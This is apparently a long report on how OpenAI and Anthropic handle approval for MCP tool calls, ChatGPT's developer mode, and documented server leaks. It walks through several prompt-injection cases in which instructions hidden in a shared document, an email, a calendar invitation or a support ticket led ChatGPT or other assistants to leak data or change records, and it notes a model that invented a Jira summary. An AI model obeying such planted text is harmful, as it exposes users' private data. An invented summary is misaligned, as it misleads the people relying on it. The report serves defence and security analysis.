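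Under `auto`, Anthropic's server evaluates each call in context, including what the user has asked for. It runs calls it classifies as safe, refuses those it classifies as high-risk, and pauses if it can't classify a call. The developer's application cannot overrule a refusal, so Anthropic enforces this control once the developer has opted in.

The server doesn't treat tool results or web pages as evidence of what the user wants, which makes it harder for a planted instruction to justify a call. But anything the application sends as a user message does count as evidence, so if an application passes on strangers' messages this way, a stranger can get the server to allow a call. Anthropic recommends `always_ask` for any tool that a stranger should not run without review.

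OpenAI opened its Agents API as a public beta on 10 September 2026. The service finds a server's tools, calls them and passes the results to the agent, so the application "does not need to handle each call", according to the September 2026 version of OpenAI's *MCP connections*. The developer can limit the tools with `allowed_tools`, but OpenAI's API reference, *Agents*, lists no approval setting for MCP servers. A session can stop to wait for the application only when the application has to run one of its own functions or reconnect the agent's working environment. OpenAI's *Session webhooks*, from the same month, lists the same two cases.

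The calendar developer would therefore allow only `search_events` on the server and define event creation as a function in the application, much as in Anthropic's Messages API. OpenAI kept the approval step in only one of the two APIs and doesn't explain why in the new service's documentation.

On 30 October, OpenAI added automatic review for eligible projects. If the developer turns it on for a session, a model approves or denies requests based on the conversation and the risk, at an extra charge. The changelog limits this to "supported tool and permission requests" and refers to a separate guide for the list. The same day, OpenAI began letting developers replace the tools in a running session, with new MCP servers taking effect at the model's next call. Anthropic's permission settings stay fixed during a session, and changes apply only to later sessions.

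| Service and version | MCP calls if the developer changes nothing | How to have a person confirm a write |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Responses API, December 2026 | Wait for the application's approval | Show the approval request to the user |
| Anthropic Messages API, November 2026 | Run immediately | Turn the tool off and build a separate step |
| Claude Managed Agents, November 2026 | Wait for the application's approval | Show the approval request to the user |
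| OpenAI Agents API, September 2026 | Run without approval | Leave the tool out and build a separate step |

An agent that works for hours can't rely on the application to send a token with every step, so both vendors offer to store credentials in vaults. In Anthropic's Managed Agents, each session refers to a vault for its credentials, which keeps them out of the agent's reusable definition. OpenAI matches vault credentials to a server's address. It also accepts a token for a single session, which it encrypts and omits from the session data it returns.

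If the developer runs an MCP server inside the agent's own environment, code that runs there, including code the agent has written, can read the server's credentials. OpenAI recommends using a trusted proxy outside the environment to keep the credentials away from that code.

### The end of OpenAI's built-in API connectors

The Responses API also has a small set of ready-made connectors for services such as Gmail, Google Calendar, Dropbox and Microsoft Teams. A developer selects one with a `connector_id` instead of a server's address. OpenAI has deprecated `connector_id` for models released after 1 September 2026. Older models still support it, and OpenAI's examples use GPT-5.2. For newer models, the developer should use the address of a remote server, or OpenAI's Secure MCP Tunnel for a private one.

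The change removes a limit that OpenAI had set. Every tool it lists for these connectors only searches or reads. The Google Calendar connector, for example, can look up events but has no tool to create or delete them. The Gmail search and read tools need a token with the scope `gmail.modify`, which suggests that the token allows more than the tools do. If a developer using these connectors forgot to set `allowed_tools`, the assistant still couldn't change data through them.

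A remote server comes with whatever tools its operator chose, and OpenAI hasn't verified it. OpenAI usually advises developers to choose the service provider's own server, but some may be unable to, because OpenAI built its connectors mainly for services that had no official MCP server. It advises extra care with third parties' servers because their operators handle the customer's data on its way to the service. The approval default still applies after a developer moves from a connector to a remote server, where there are more potential problems to catch.

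### A safe default or the developer's judgement

One argument for leaving approval to developers is that they know more than the vendor about what a tool call will do. The vendor sees the tool's name, its description and perhaps a label that may be wrong, while the developer knows whether `create_event` writes to a chief executive's calendar or to a test account. The developer can also write a more useful approval prompt than a generic one, for instance by showing that the new event clashes with another.

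Some applications run with no user present to approve actions. For example, Anthropic lets developers use MCP servers in batch requests, which an approval step would stall. Too many approval prompts can also do harm, because people stop reading them. In slides about coding agents, UT Austin attributes this fatigue to the rules that determine which actions need approval.

These are good reasons for letting developers turn approval off, but not for having it off by default. A developer who knows the application well can change OpenAI's default with one line, for one tool or for the whole server. The default matters for developers who haven't considered the question. If approval is on and a developer forgets about it, the application stalls in its first test and they fix it. If approval is off, the application works in every test, and the developer may discover the mistake only when a planted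 instruction makes the model change somebody's data.

The safe default of pausing for approval may protect far fewer users than its place in the documentation suggests. Developers copy examples, and OpenAI's older guide showed approval set to `never` even with a write tool in the list. Neither vendor's documentation gives figures for how many applications keep approvals on, or how many show approval requests to a person.

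Removing a tool such as `delete_all_events` is safer than asking for approval to use it, because nobody can approve a call by mistake if the model can't make it. But removal doesn't help with `create_event`, which the assistant needs, and in the Messages API every tool is on until the developer turns it off. Anthropic chose a cautious default in Managed Agents because a server may add new tools. That reason applies equally to a Messages API request without an allowlist or a pinned list.

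It is better to hold tool calls for approval by default and let the developer exempt named tools, as the Responses API and Managed Agents both do. A developer can still exempt the tools that an unattended overnight job needs, and colleagues can find and question the exemption because it is written in the code.

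## ChatGPT's developer mode and its warnings, September 2025 to 2026

OpenAI lifted ChatGPT's search-and-fetch restriction on 10 September 2025, but only for people who turned on a new setting called developer mode. This mode let ChatGPT call any tool that a remote MCP server offered, including tools that change data. In the earlier example, the ticket server's maker no longer had to rename `search_tickets`, and ChatGPT could also use `close_ticket`.

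### The September 2025 beta

The mode began as a web beta for Plus and Pro subscribers, who paid $20 and $200 a month, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI announced it in the thread *MCP server tools now in ChatGPT* on its developer forum and posted a demonstration video on X. The mode does not appear in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), which have entries for 9 and 15 September 2025 but none in between.

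To turn the mode on, a subscriber opened ChatGPT's settings and went to Connectors, then Advanced, then Developer mode. The subscriber could then add a remote server, which could use OAuth to identify the user or require no sign-in. In the September 2026 version of OpenAI's guide, *ChatGPT Developer mode*, the user also has to choose developer mode within a conversation and select the servers for that conversation. This gives the user some control over which tools a session combines.

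In OpenAI's video, ChatGPT used a connector for the payment company Stripe to check a balance and, after a confirmation, create a customer's invoice. It then refunded a payment through Stripe and told the customer in a Slack message sent through Zapier.

Several early users on the forum reported errors when ChatGPT tried to call their tools. One developer, whose server had more than 70 tools, found that ChatGPT worked much better with about half of them turned off. Others asked when the Team plan would get developer mode, because custom connectors on that plan still allowed only search and fetch.

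### The three risks in the warning

OpenAI calls developer mode "powerful but dangerous" and says it is for developers who know how to configure and test connections safely. The company warns of prompt injection, mistaken write actions that destroy data, and malicious servers that try to steal information. The warning's wording has barely changed since the launch.

Write tools made prompt injection more dangerous, because a planted instruction could now make ChatGPT change data as well as leak it. In the refund demonstration, ChatGPT could access payments and send messages in the same session. If a customer had hidden an instruction in an invoice's notes, the model might have refunded a different payment or sent another customer's details to Slack.

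ChatGPT can make mistaken writes even without an attacker. An employee might ask it to close duplicate tickets, and it might close the originals instead. One forum user connected Atlassian's server and asked for a summary of a Jira issue. The user reported that ChatGPT called the right tool and received the data, then made up a summary of something completely different. The user could ignore a bad summary, but with a write tool the model could have saved it to the company's records.

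A malicious server can record whatever ChatGPT sends it, as it could under the search-and-fetch restriction. A server run by an honest operator can also become dangerous if someone breaks into it. The Decoder's *OpenAI has launched Developer Mode for ChatGPT* notes that a compromised server could read or alter a user's data.

### The controls that came with the mode

By default, ChatGPT asked for confirmation before write actions. It used the `readOnlyHint` label to identify read-only tools and treated any tool without the label as a write tool, as the MCP specification recommends. As a result, ChatGPT also asked before harmless searches on the many servers without labels, which may teach users to click through the prompts.

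The user could also expand each tool call to see a full record of its input and output in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. Suppose the employee asks ChatGPT to close the ticket about the March invoice. The input might look like this:

```json
{
  "ticket_ids": [4812, 4813, 4820],
  "notify_customers": true
}
```

The employee asked the model to close one ticket, but it is about to close three and notify the customers. Anyone who reads the input before approving the call can stop the mistake. The output appears only after the call has run, so reading it can't prevent a bad write, but it can expose errors such as the invented Jira summary. Neither the input nor the output shows what else the server did with the data.

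Users could turn individual tools on or off in a connector's settings. Turning off a dangerous tool protects users better than a prompt does, provided they recognise the danger from the tool's name and description. A refresh button on the same page fetched new tools, descriptions and server instructions. The server's author also wrote the instructions, which were meant to guide the model across all the tools, so users had a reason to check them after a refresh.

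A user could also tell ChatGPT to remember an approval or refusal for a tool. The choice lasted for the rest of the conversation, and ChatGPT required a new decision in a new conversation or after the user refreshed the page. A careless approval therefore couldn't carry over to other conversations, but it could still do harm in the current one. If the employee approves `close_ticket` and asks ChatGPT to remember the choice, a planted instruction in the next ticket could make the model close dozens more without further approval. OpenAI advises users to let ChatGPT remember an approval only if they trust the application to make further changes unsupervised.

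The guide also includes sample prompts that tell the model what to avoid. One asks ChatGPT to open a pull request, a proposal to change a project's code, and adds "Do not push directly to main", the project's primary version. Such an instruction may reduce mistakes, but nothing enforces it. The model can misinterpret it, or planted text can lead the model to do something else. If the server has a separate tool for pushing code, turning that tool off is safer.

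### When a server labels a write as read-only

The confirmation and the rule for unlabelled tools both depend on how the server's developer labels its tools. If the ticket server's developer leaves `close_ticket` unlabelled, ChatGPT treats it as a write and asks the employee first. If the developer sets `readOnlyHint` to true on the same tool, ChatGPT treats it as a read, and the model can close a ticket without asking.

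The rule for unlabelled tools adds prompts when an author forgets the labels, but an author can still avoid the prompts by labelling a tool falsely. The two controls therefore work well against the model's mistakes on an honest server, but poorly against the malicious servers that OpenAI warns about.

Developers can also mislabel tools by mistake. A developer might label `get_ticket` as read-only even though the service marks a ticket as seen whenever somebody opens it. That is probably harmless, but a `run_report` tool with the same label might email the report to a whole department.

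OpenAI writes in its guide that ChatGPT respects `readOnlyHint`, and it lists no exception for unreviewed servers. In practice, ChatGPT relies on a server's labels once the user adds the server. The MCP specification permits this because it lets clients decide which servers to trust, but a user who has just pasted in an address may know very little about the server's operator.

OpenAI had already built a stricter alternative in the Responses API, which by default pauses for approval regardless of labels. The same rule in ChatGPT would have produced many more approval requests, which users might have accepted without reading. It would also have given users a chance to stop a search query that contained too much information. Developer mode runs such a query without approval even if every label is correct, because it treats a search as a read.

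OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (June 2026) lists other checks that don't depend entirely on the label: scanning when an organisation adds a custom server, checks on actions that can write, moderation of tool calls, and blocking of known malicious domains. These may catch some mislabelled tools, such as one named `delete_all_events` with a read-only label. They can't reliably catch a mislabelled tool with an innocent name, because the code runs on the operator's server, where OpenAI can't inspect it.

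### Who may use write actions

Developer mode reached individual subscribers before it reached organisations. By October 2025, OpenAI's list of eligible accounts had grown to Pro, Plus, Business, Enterprise and Education, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Adds Full MCP Support to ChatGPT Developer Mode*. (Business is the later name of the Team plan.)

That same month, users began to complain that the mode had stopped working. In the forum thread *Custom MCP connector no longer showing all tools as enabled*, people reported that all their tools except search and fetch were greyed out. One wrote that Plus had just lost custom servers, and another said a server that had worked on Plus two weeks earlier no longer did.

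Some of this was a bug. In a later part of *MCP server tools now in ChatGPT*, one participant blamed the interface, another said a fix was coming, and several then reported that their tools worked again. But a participant also wrote that OpenAI had changed its documentation and removed Plus from the list for custom MCP. A different user concluded that Plus and Pro subscribers could still use custom connectors, but only in developer mode.

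OpenAI's help centre describes a narrower rule for individuals. Pro subscribers could connect servers in developer mode with read and fetch permissions only, according to an unofficial copy of OpenAI's *Developer mode, apps and full MCP connectors in ChatGPT [beta]* from about December 2025. The same page announces a beta of full MCP support for Business, Enterprise and Edu plans. On Business, only administrators and owners could use developer mode, and each had to turn it on for themselves. Enterprise and Edu administrators could also give selected members access. On all three plans, an administrator or owner had to publish a connector before the rest of the organisation could use it.

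At that time, OpenAI's own connectors could only search. OpenAI told organisations that wanted ChatGPT to change data to use custom connectors, which relied on servers it had not built, and made the organisations responsible for checking whether these connectors were safe.

OpenAI's two sets of documents still conflicted in autumn 2026. Its developer guide listed Plus and Pro as eligible, while *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, a help page from October, limited full MCP support to organisations.

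| Source and date | What personal plans could do |
|---|---|
| VentureBeat, September 2025 | Plus and Pro could read and write |
| InfoQ, October 2025 | Plus and Pro were eligible for reads and writes |
| OpenAI help page, about December 2025 | Pro could only read and fetch; no rule for Plus |
| OpenAI developer guide, June 2026 | Plus and Pro were eligible, with write tools available |
| OpenAI developer guide, September 2026 | Plus and Pro were eligible, with write tools available |
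| OpenAI help page, October 2026 | Pro could only read and fetch; no rule for Plus |

OpenAI writes in the developer guide that all of an app's tools are available, "including write actions", and makes no exception for Plus or Pro. This counts against reconciling the guide with the help page by reading the guide as a list of who can turn on the mode and the help page as a list of who can use write tools once it is on.

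For Pro, the help page is probably the better guide. It is more recent, it addresses the question directly, the limit has stayed the same since about December 2025, and it matches the reports of greyed-out tools. MCP Playground Online, which offers tools for testing MCP servers, wrote in 2026 that custom connectors were read-only on both Plus and Pro. That is weak evidence for Plus, because the company may have taken the claim from the same help page. It remains unclear whether Plus subscribers can use write actions.

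OpenAI doesn't explain on its help page how it separates reads from writes for Pro subscribers. If it relies on `readOnlyHint`, a server could bypass the limit by labeling a write tool as read-only, just as it could to avoid a confirmation.

In the 2026 forum thread *Write actions blocked on custom MCP server*, the owner of a Business workspace reported that read tools worked but write tools didn't, although OpenAI's feature table listed write actions for Business. The owner had turned on developer mode for their own account, but the workspace-wide setting had an "Enterprise" badge and no switch. The server had no record of the blocked calls, which suggests that ChatGPT stopped them before they left OpenAI's cloud.

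### From one switch to a warning for each server

OpenAI moved the developer mode switch several times. In June 2026 it was under Apps and Advanced settings, and OpenAI had labelled the guide "Elevated risk". By September it was under Security and login. On 18 May 2026, OpenAI removed the word "beta" from the steps for creating an app, but the *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu release notes* (2026) describe this as only a change of label. OpenAI still called developer mode a beta in the June whitepaper.

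In late September 2026, the guide still included turning on developer mode as a step before adding a server. OpenAI wrote in its October help page that this step was no longer needed. Users open the plugins page, choose "Add custom MCP server", and enter a name, the server's address and a sign-in method. They then review a risk warning, tick a box marked "I understand and want to continue", and create the plugin. They have to repeat this process for each server, and account or workspace rules still apply.

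OpenAI's developer documentation changed in the same way. An earlier version of *Connect and test your plugin* told developers to test a server in developer mode. A later version tells them to test it in ChatGPT and describes the same tick box, but has no step for turning on developer mode.

The new warning is better timed. Someone who turned on developer mode in September 2025 to test their own server could add a stranger's server six months later without returning to that setting. Now they have to acknowledge the risk while the stranger's server address is on the screen.

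The user sees the warning before the server's tools, which ChatGPT lists only after the user has ticked the box acknowledging the risk and created the plugin. The user must still install the plugin before using it, so they can read the list first and change their mind. They don't have to acknowledge the risk again, even if the list includes a tool such as `delete_all_events`.

The change also means that people who aren't developers no longer have to find a setting whose name suggests it isn't for them. In workspaces, administrators can still decide who may add a server. On personal accounts that may connect custom servers, the tick box has largely replaced the developer-mode switch.

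### Is a warning enough?

On the day of the launch, Simon Willison called the feature dangerous in *ChatGPT Developer Mode*, a Hacker News thread started by meetpateltech. He wondered how many people would turn it on without understanding the risks. He wrote that it had plenty of warnings, "but we all know how much attention people pay to those". He was confident that most people experimenting with MCP still didn't understand how prompt injection works or why it is such a serious threat.

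Other participants discussed whether software could prevent the attacks that the warning couldn't. One half-seriously suggested using a second model to detect malicious instructions in the text before the main model reads it. Others replied that such a filter would slow down every call and flag harmless text, and that a model capable of recognising the attacks could be vulnerable to them too. Another commenter mocked the idea that a user could solve the problem by telling the model to ignore prompt injections.

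VentureBeat was more favourable. It considered the mode potentially risky but concluded that OpenAI seemed to be "prioritizing responsible use", because the company kept confirmations in place and expected developers to inspect tool calls. The trade site DevOps.com, in *ChatGPT Developer Mode*, repeated OpenAI's warning and said the mode was "not for everyone". On OpenAI's forum, most early complaints were that the mode didn't work or lacked features, such as support for local servers, which Claude already had.

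A warning is easiest to justify when developers test servers they wrote themselves. They know the code, have no reason to mislabel their own tools, and can use a test account with nothing valuable in it. They also can't test a write tool without letting the model write. The confirmation and the JSON record suit this work well because developers want to see exactly what the model sends. Prompt injection can still occur if the test data includes text from strangers, but developers can control what the data includes.

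At launch, OpenAI let anyone with a Plus or Pro subscription turn on developer mode, without checking whether they were a developer. Some subscribers wanted it for purposes other than writing their own servers. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who asked for a list of servers that worked with it. One participant in OpenAI's forum thread asked how to connect GitHub, and another wanted to build ChatGPT apps "without coding". These are only a few posts, but such users had little more than the warning to help them judge other people's servers.

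OpenAI's whitepaper describes a better safeguard for organisations, where only owners and administrators can add custom servers, so that regular users "cannot inadvertently add unvetted integrations". (According to the help page, Enterprise and Edu administrators can also authorise selected members.) Each employee then has to link their own account before using the server. This arrangement doesn't depend on the employee reading a warning, but it does depend on an administrator checking the server properly. OpenAI says it doesn't vet or certify custom servers, and advises organisations to treat anything they send to one as shared with an outsider.

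Individual subscribers have no administrator to do this for them. If OpenAI does limit them to reading and fetching, as its help page indicates for Pro, that limit protects their data from mistaken changes better than the warning does, but it doesn't stop a server from collecting what they put in a query. ChatGPT could help with that risk by showing each tool's name, description and arguments before the tick box, so that users know what information a server requests before connecting it.

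## What attacks, leaks and tests showed about the controls, 2025 to 2026

Remote MCP servers exposed customers' data in two well-documented cases, at the software company Asana in 2025 and the German web host Mittwald in 2026. The flaws were in the companies' own servers, where the warnings, tool labels and approval prompts in ChatGPT and Claude have no effect. Security researchers also showed several times that instructions planted in a document, an email or a calendar invitation could make ChatGPT leak data from connected accounts. The researchers' accounts of these demonstrations describe no real victims.

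### Asana's data exposure

Asana, a project management software company, released its MCP server on 1 May 2025 as one of the launch services for Claude's Integrations. A bug in the server, apparently present since the launch, could show users data from other organisations. According to the security company UpGuard (2025), Asana discovered the bug on 4 June and took the server offline.

The exposed data could include tasks, project details, comments and uploaded files. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reports that about 1,000 customers were affected. There was no sign that anyone had viewed another organisation's data, but Asana asked customers to review what they had retrieved through the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs.

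ChatGPT can't have played much part in the Asana leak, because it accepted its first custom connectors on the day Asana took its MCP server down. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* does mention ChatGPT as one of the products that could use the server.

An approval prompt would not have prevented the leak. If an employee had asked Claude for a project's overdue tasks, the prompt would have shown an ordinary search, which the employee would have had no reason to refuse. Another company's tasks would have appeared only in the results. A ban on write actions would not have helped either, because reading was enough to expose the data.

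Asana fixed its code and required customers to reconnect manually, so that they would know about the problem before they used the server again.

### Stolen session tokens at Mittwald

Mittwald's MCP server let customers manage their websites and hosting through AI assistants. In autumn 2026, an attacker used a flaw in the server to steal session tokens, which keep users signed in after they log in. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) reconstructs the attack from Mittwald's statements.

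The attacker first tested the flaw on 21 October, then spent several days registering test accounts and acting like an ordinary customer. He exploited it on 27 October. Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour on 4 November, traced it to the MCP server and switched the server off. It later counted 56 compromised customer projects.

Each stolen token gave the attacker access to everything its owner could reach in Mittwald's control panel. The attacker didn't need passwords or second factors, because the customers had already signed in. Mittwald revoked all tokens, temporarily disabled logins to the control panel, and began to offer passkeys, which replace passwords. Stronger logins don't protect a session after the user has signed in, as David points out about two-factor authentication.

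The attacker exploited the server directly, so it made no difference which assistant a customer had connected or how carefully they had set it up. Turning off the server's write tools in the assistant wouldn't have helped, because that doesn't narrow the token's permissions. Narrower tokens, such as one that can only read a single project, would have limited the damage, but users can choose them only if the service offers them.

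### Flaws in other MCP software

Other organisations found flaws in their servers before anyone was known to have been harmed. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital agency and an Indonesian city all fixed the same flaw, called server-side request forgery. It lets an outsider make a server send requests to addresses the outsider chooses, which may include systems inside the organisation's own network.

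In November 2026, the security firm Alt Security said it had found dozens of flaws in software built around MCP. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that developers had released fixes for the five flaws the firm had identified publicly, but many of those it had disclosed privately still had none. The researchers did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems. Trend Micro's *Cloud ist das neue Schlachtfeld für MCP-Sicherheit* reports that exposed MCP servers almost tripled in number within months.

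These reports make it plausible that many servers have serious flaws, but they don't give a failure rate because they list only the flawed servers. They also don't show how many ChatGPT or Claude users had connected to those servers.

The software that connects to servers can also have flaws. According to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026), a malicious server could redirect the sign-in exchange of an application built with MCP's official Python toolkit. Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 fixed it. The flaw would have affected ChatGPT or Claude only if their clouds used the vulnerable code.

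A widely reported finding by OX Security applies less well to remote connectors. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, the company's researchers ran commands on six official services through the mechanism that starts local MCP servers. A ChatGPT or Claude user adds a remote connector by entering a web address rather than a command to run, so the vendor doesn't have to start a program on the user's behalf.

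Anthropic told OX Security that it did not consider this a valid vulnerability because the change required "explicit user permission". The researchers replied that Anthropic couldn't expect tens of thousands of developers to each find and fix the problem. Anthropic later advised caution with such servers and left developers responsible for secure code.

A malicious package called postmark-mcp also harmed users, who had installed it to send email through their assistants. In version 1.0.16, its developer added one line that sent a copy of every email to an outside server. The copied messages included password resets and invoices, according to Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem*. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week.

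Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic hosted postmark-mcp, but the operator of a remote server could make the same change, and it would be harder to discover. Investigators could examine postmark-mcp because its users had a copy, whereas a remote server's code stays with its operator. Even if the assistant's approval prompt showed the correct recipient and message, the server could add the extra recipient after the user approved.

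### Leaks through ChatGPT's built-in connectors

OpenAI supplied the Google Drive and Gmail connectors itself, so users didn't have to trust an unknown server. But the model could still read text written by strangers.

In August 2025, researchers at the security company Zenity showed that instructions hidden in a document could make ChatGPT leak API keys, which are credentials for software services, from a user's Google Drive. When the user asked for a summary of the document, ChatGPT searched the Drive for the keys and sent them out through a web address. In Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, the user uploads the document to ChatGPT, but The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reports that the attacker only had to share it with the user.

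The attack worked partly because the model followed instructions from a document. ChatGPT already checked whether an address was safe before loading anything from it. This check stopped Zenity's first attempt but accepted an address on a reputable hosting service. The attack required no approval from the user. OpenAI patched the flaw, and a Google executive quoted by TechSpot said the problem wasn't specific to Google's platform.

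Researchers at Radware, another security company, found a similar flaw in ChatGPT's deep research agent and called it ShadowLeak. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* credits Gabi Nakibly, Zvika Babo and Maor Uziel with the discovery. One email with hidden instructions could make ChatGPT leak data from a user's Gmail inbox while it prepared a report. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025) reports that the researchers had no evidence that attackers had used the flaw.

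Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 and OpenAI patched it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). Insurance Journal dates the fix to September.

Deep research had read-only access to Gmail, and users had to select Gmail as a source for each request. Neither restriction stopped the leak, because the data left through a link. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* explains that the data left directly from OpenAI's cloud, where an employer's security software couldn't detect it. With a hosted connector, the vendor may be the only one able to stop such a leak in progress.

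### OpenAI's successive fixes

After ShadowLeak, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from changing a link before opening it. Babo found a way around this and reported it in September 2025. His attack, ZombieAgent, could leak data from services such as Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub. He also showed that an attacker could keep receiving a user's later conversations and spread the attack to other people. OpenAI fixed the flaws in mid-December, and Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026.

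Later that month, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) described a stricter rule. ChatGPT opens an address automatically only if an independent web crawler has already found that exact address. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so the addresses it finds are unlikely to contain their private data. If the crawler hasn't found the address, ChatGPT tries a different website or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

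This rule would probably have stopped the Google Drive attack. The hosting service was reputable, but the full address contained the user's keys, so the crawler could hardly have found it beforehand.

OpenAI acknowledges that the rule doesn't make a web page trustworthy or remove harmful instructions from it. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the blog Embrace The Red, proposes also limiting repeated visits to the same address, though small amounts of data could still leak. The post also warns that some OpenAI developers might not know about the safeguard and might leave it out of features they build.

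The rule covers web addresses, but data can also leave in the arguments of a tool call, as in the earlier shipping example.

In March 2026, OpenAI described a related safeguard called Safe Url, which detects when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), Safe Url covers searches and page visits in deep research. ChatGPT apps run in a sandbox that can detect unexpected communications and ask for consent. OpenAI doesn't mention the arguments of MCP tool calls in that article, so it is unclear whether Safe Url would catch the shipping query.

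### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI also introduced a much blunter control, Lockdown Mode, which *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes as an optional setting for people at higher risk. OpenAI announced it in February 2026 and was extending it to personal accounts by June, according to Willison (2026).

The mode limits network requests that could carry stolen data out. On personal accounts and self-managed Business accounts, it blocks write actions and live access to connectors, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reports. ChatGPT can still use data it has already synced from a service. In managed workspaces, administrators decide which apps and actions remain available.

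Willison, who has long warned about prompt injection, liked the design, which doesn't require the model to recognise every malicious instruction. A planted instruction may still distort an answer, as OpenAI warns, but there are fewer ways for it to send data to an attacker.

People who use remote MCP servers lose a lot when they turn the mode on, because live access is the main reason to connect one. The employee from the earlier examples could no longer check the ticket system or close a ticket through ChatGPT. Most people will probably leave the mode off, and OpenAI recommends it only for a minority. OpenAI says in *Elevated Risk labels* that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address the risks of some network features, especially prompt injection.

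### A calendar invitation and a support ticket

In September 2025, two days after OpenAI launched developer mode, Eito Miyamura of the security start-up EdisonWatch posted a demonstration of an attack on ChatGPT. The attacker needed only the victim's email address to send a calendar invitation with hidden instructions. The victim didn't have to accept the invitation. When the victim asked ChatGPT to help prepare for the day, ChatGPT read the invitation, searched the victim's email for sensitive information and sent it to the attacker.

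Press accounts differ on which connectors were involved. Tom's Hardware's *Compromised Google Calendar invites can hijack ChatGPT’s Gmail connector and leak emails* links the attack to OpenAI's built-in Google connectors. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT’s Calendar Integration Can Be Exploited to Steal Emails* links it to the new support for MCP tools, which was available only in developer mode. SecurityWeek's account is more plausible because the attack involved sending an email, and OpenAI's own connectors could only search at that time.

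The model followed the instructions in the invitation, but the attack worked only if the user manually approved ChatGPT's actions. An attentive user could have seen a stranger's address in the approval prompt and refused. EdisonWatch didn't report the finding to OpenAI, because this type of attack was already known and affected other companies' products too.

Researchers at Cato demonstrated a similar attack against Atlassian's remote MCP server in June 2025. An outsider submitted a support ticket containing hidden instructions. When an employee used an AI tool to process the ticket, the tool followed the instructions with the employee's permissions. It could copy internal data into the ticket, where the outsider could read it, or change the company's records.

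Willison (2025) called this a classic case of the lethal trifecta. One server supplied all three parts: the company's private data, the stranger's ticket and a place to write the stolen information. The attack therefore didn't need a second connector. The advice to choose a service's official server wouldn't have helped, because the attack used Atlassian's official server.

In a note to customers, Atlassian called using MCP clients "a customer-elected action" and suggested precautions. Anthropic had given OX Security a similar answer about local servers. Customers did choose to connect these tools, but someone who connects a ticket system can't easily tell which future ticket will contain an attack.

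### Company data in a personal Claude account

Bold Security found a problem in Claude that involved no malicious text. When a company's administrator approves a connector such as Slack, employees may also be able to link the company's Slack to their personal Claude accounts, either deliberately or because they are signed in to the wrong account. Bold Security's *Account confusion risk in Claude Connectors allows corporate data exfiltration* reports that security teams rarely see such connections or the data that passes through them.

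The administrator's approval works as intended in the company's Claude account, but it doesn't cover the employee's personal account. The employee has permission to read the Slack messages, so the messages can end up in an account the company can't manage even if the model and the server both work correctly. An approval prompt wouldn't help, because the same employee would answer it.

### One measured success rate

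OpenAI reports that an email attack on deep research, which external researchers disclosed to it in 2025, worked in 50% of tests. OpenAI published part of the email, which looks like an ordinary follow-up to a meeting about staff changes but contains instructions to send an employee's details to a supposedly approved company system.

A 50% success rate would be dangerous if an attacker could keep trying. If the attempts were independent, three emails would give the attacker an 88% chance of at least one success. But if the first email fails, the next two might well fail too if they are similar.

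The figure is a poor measure of ChatGPT's ordinary risk because it covers one attack and one request, in which the user told ChatGPT to check every source that might contain information about a new employee process. This broad request probably made the attack easier. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tests or name the model. It says most attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses, but doesn't give a refusal rate. The result also doesn't apply to Claude, or to an MCP write tool that requires approval.

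The test is more useful as evidence against relying on filters. OpenAI writes that filters designed to separate malicious text from ordinary text usually miss elaborate attacks like this one. To detect that the email is false, a filter might need information about whether the meeting took place and whether the company uses that system.

OpenAI compares the model to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie successfully, so the employer limits how much the worker can refund. The equivalent for a connector is to withhold tools or restrict access tokens. If ChatGPT can read an employee's payroll record but has no way to send it anywhere, a convincing malicious email can do less harm.

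### What approval prompts can show

An approval prompt can stop an attack only if it shows the harmful action. In most of these cases, either there was no prompt or there was nothing suspicious for it to show.

| Case | Where the fault lay | What an approval prompt could have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Asana, 2025 | Server | An ordinary query |
| Mittwald, 2026 | Server | Nothing, because the attacker didn't use the customer's assistant |
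| Google Drive in ChatGPT, 2025 | Model and link check | The address, if ChatGPT had asked before opening links |
| Gmail in deep research, 2025 | Model and link handling | The address, if ChatGPT had asked before opening links |
| Calendar in ChatGPT, 2025 | Model and the person's approval | An email to a stranger |
| Atlassian's server, 2025 | Model | A change to a ticket, if the application asked before writes |
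| Personal Claude accounts | Control over accounts | An ordinary query |

In the calendar and Atlassian cases, much would have depended on whether the user read the approval prompt. Miyamura told SecurityWeek that "decision fatigue is a real thing" and that ordinary people would keep clicking approve. He had a commercial interest in this view, since EdisonWatch sells tools that enforce company rules on AI systems. His demonstration showed that the attack works if the user clicks approve, but it didn't measure how many unsuspecting users would.

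OpenAI has no obvious commercial reason to play down its own warnings, and it shares some of this concern. In January 2026 it said it had decided against limiting ChatGPT to well-known websites, partly because frequent false alarms "can train people to click through prompts without thinking". Developer mode's prompts for unlabelled tools could have the same effect.

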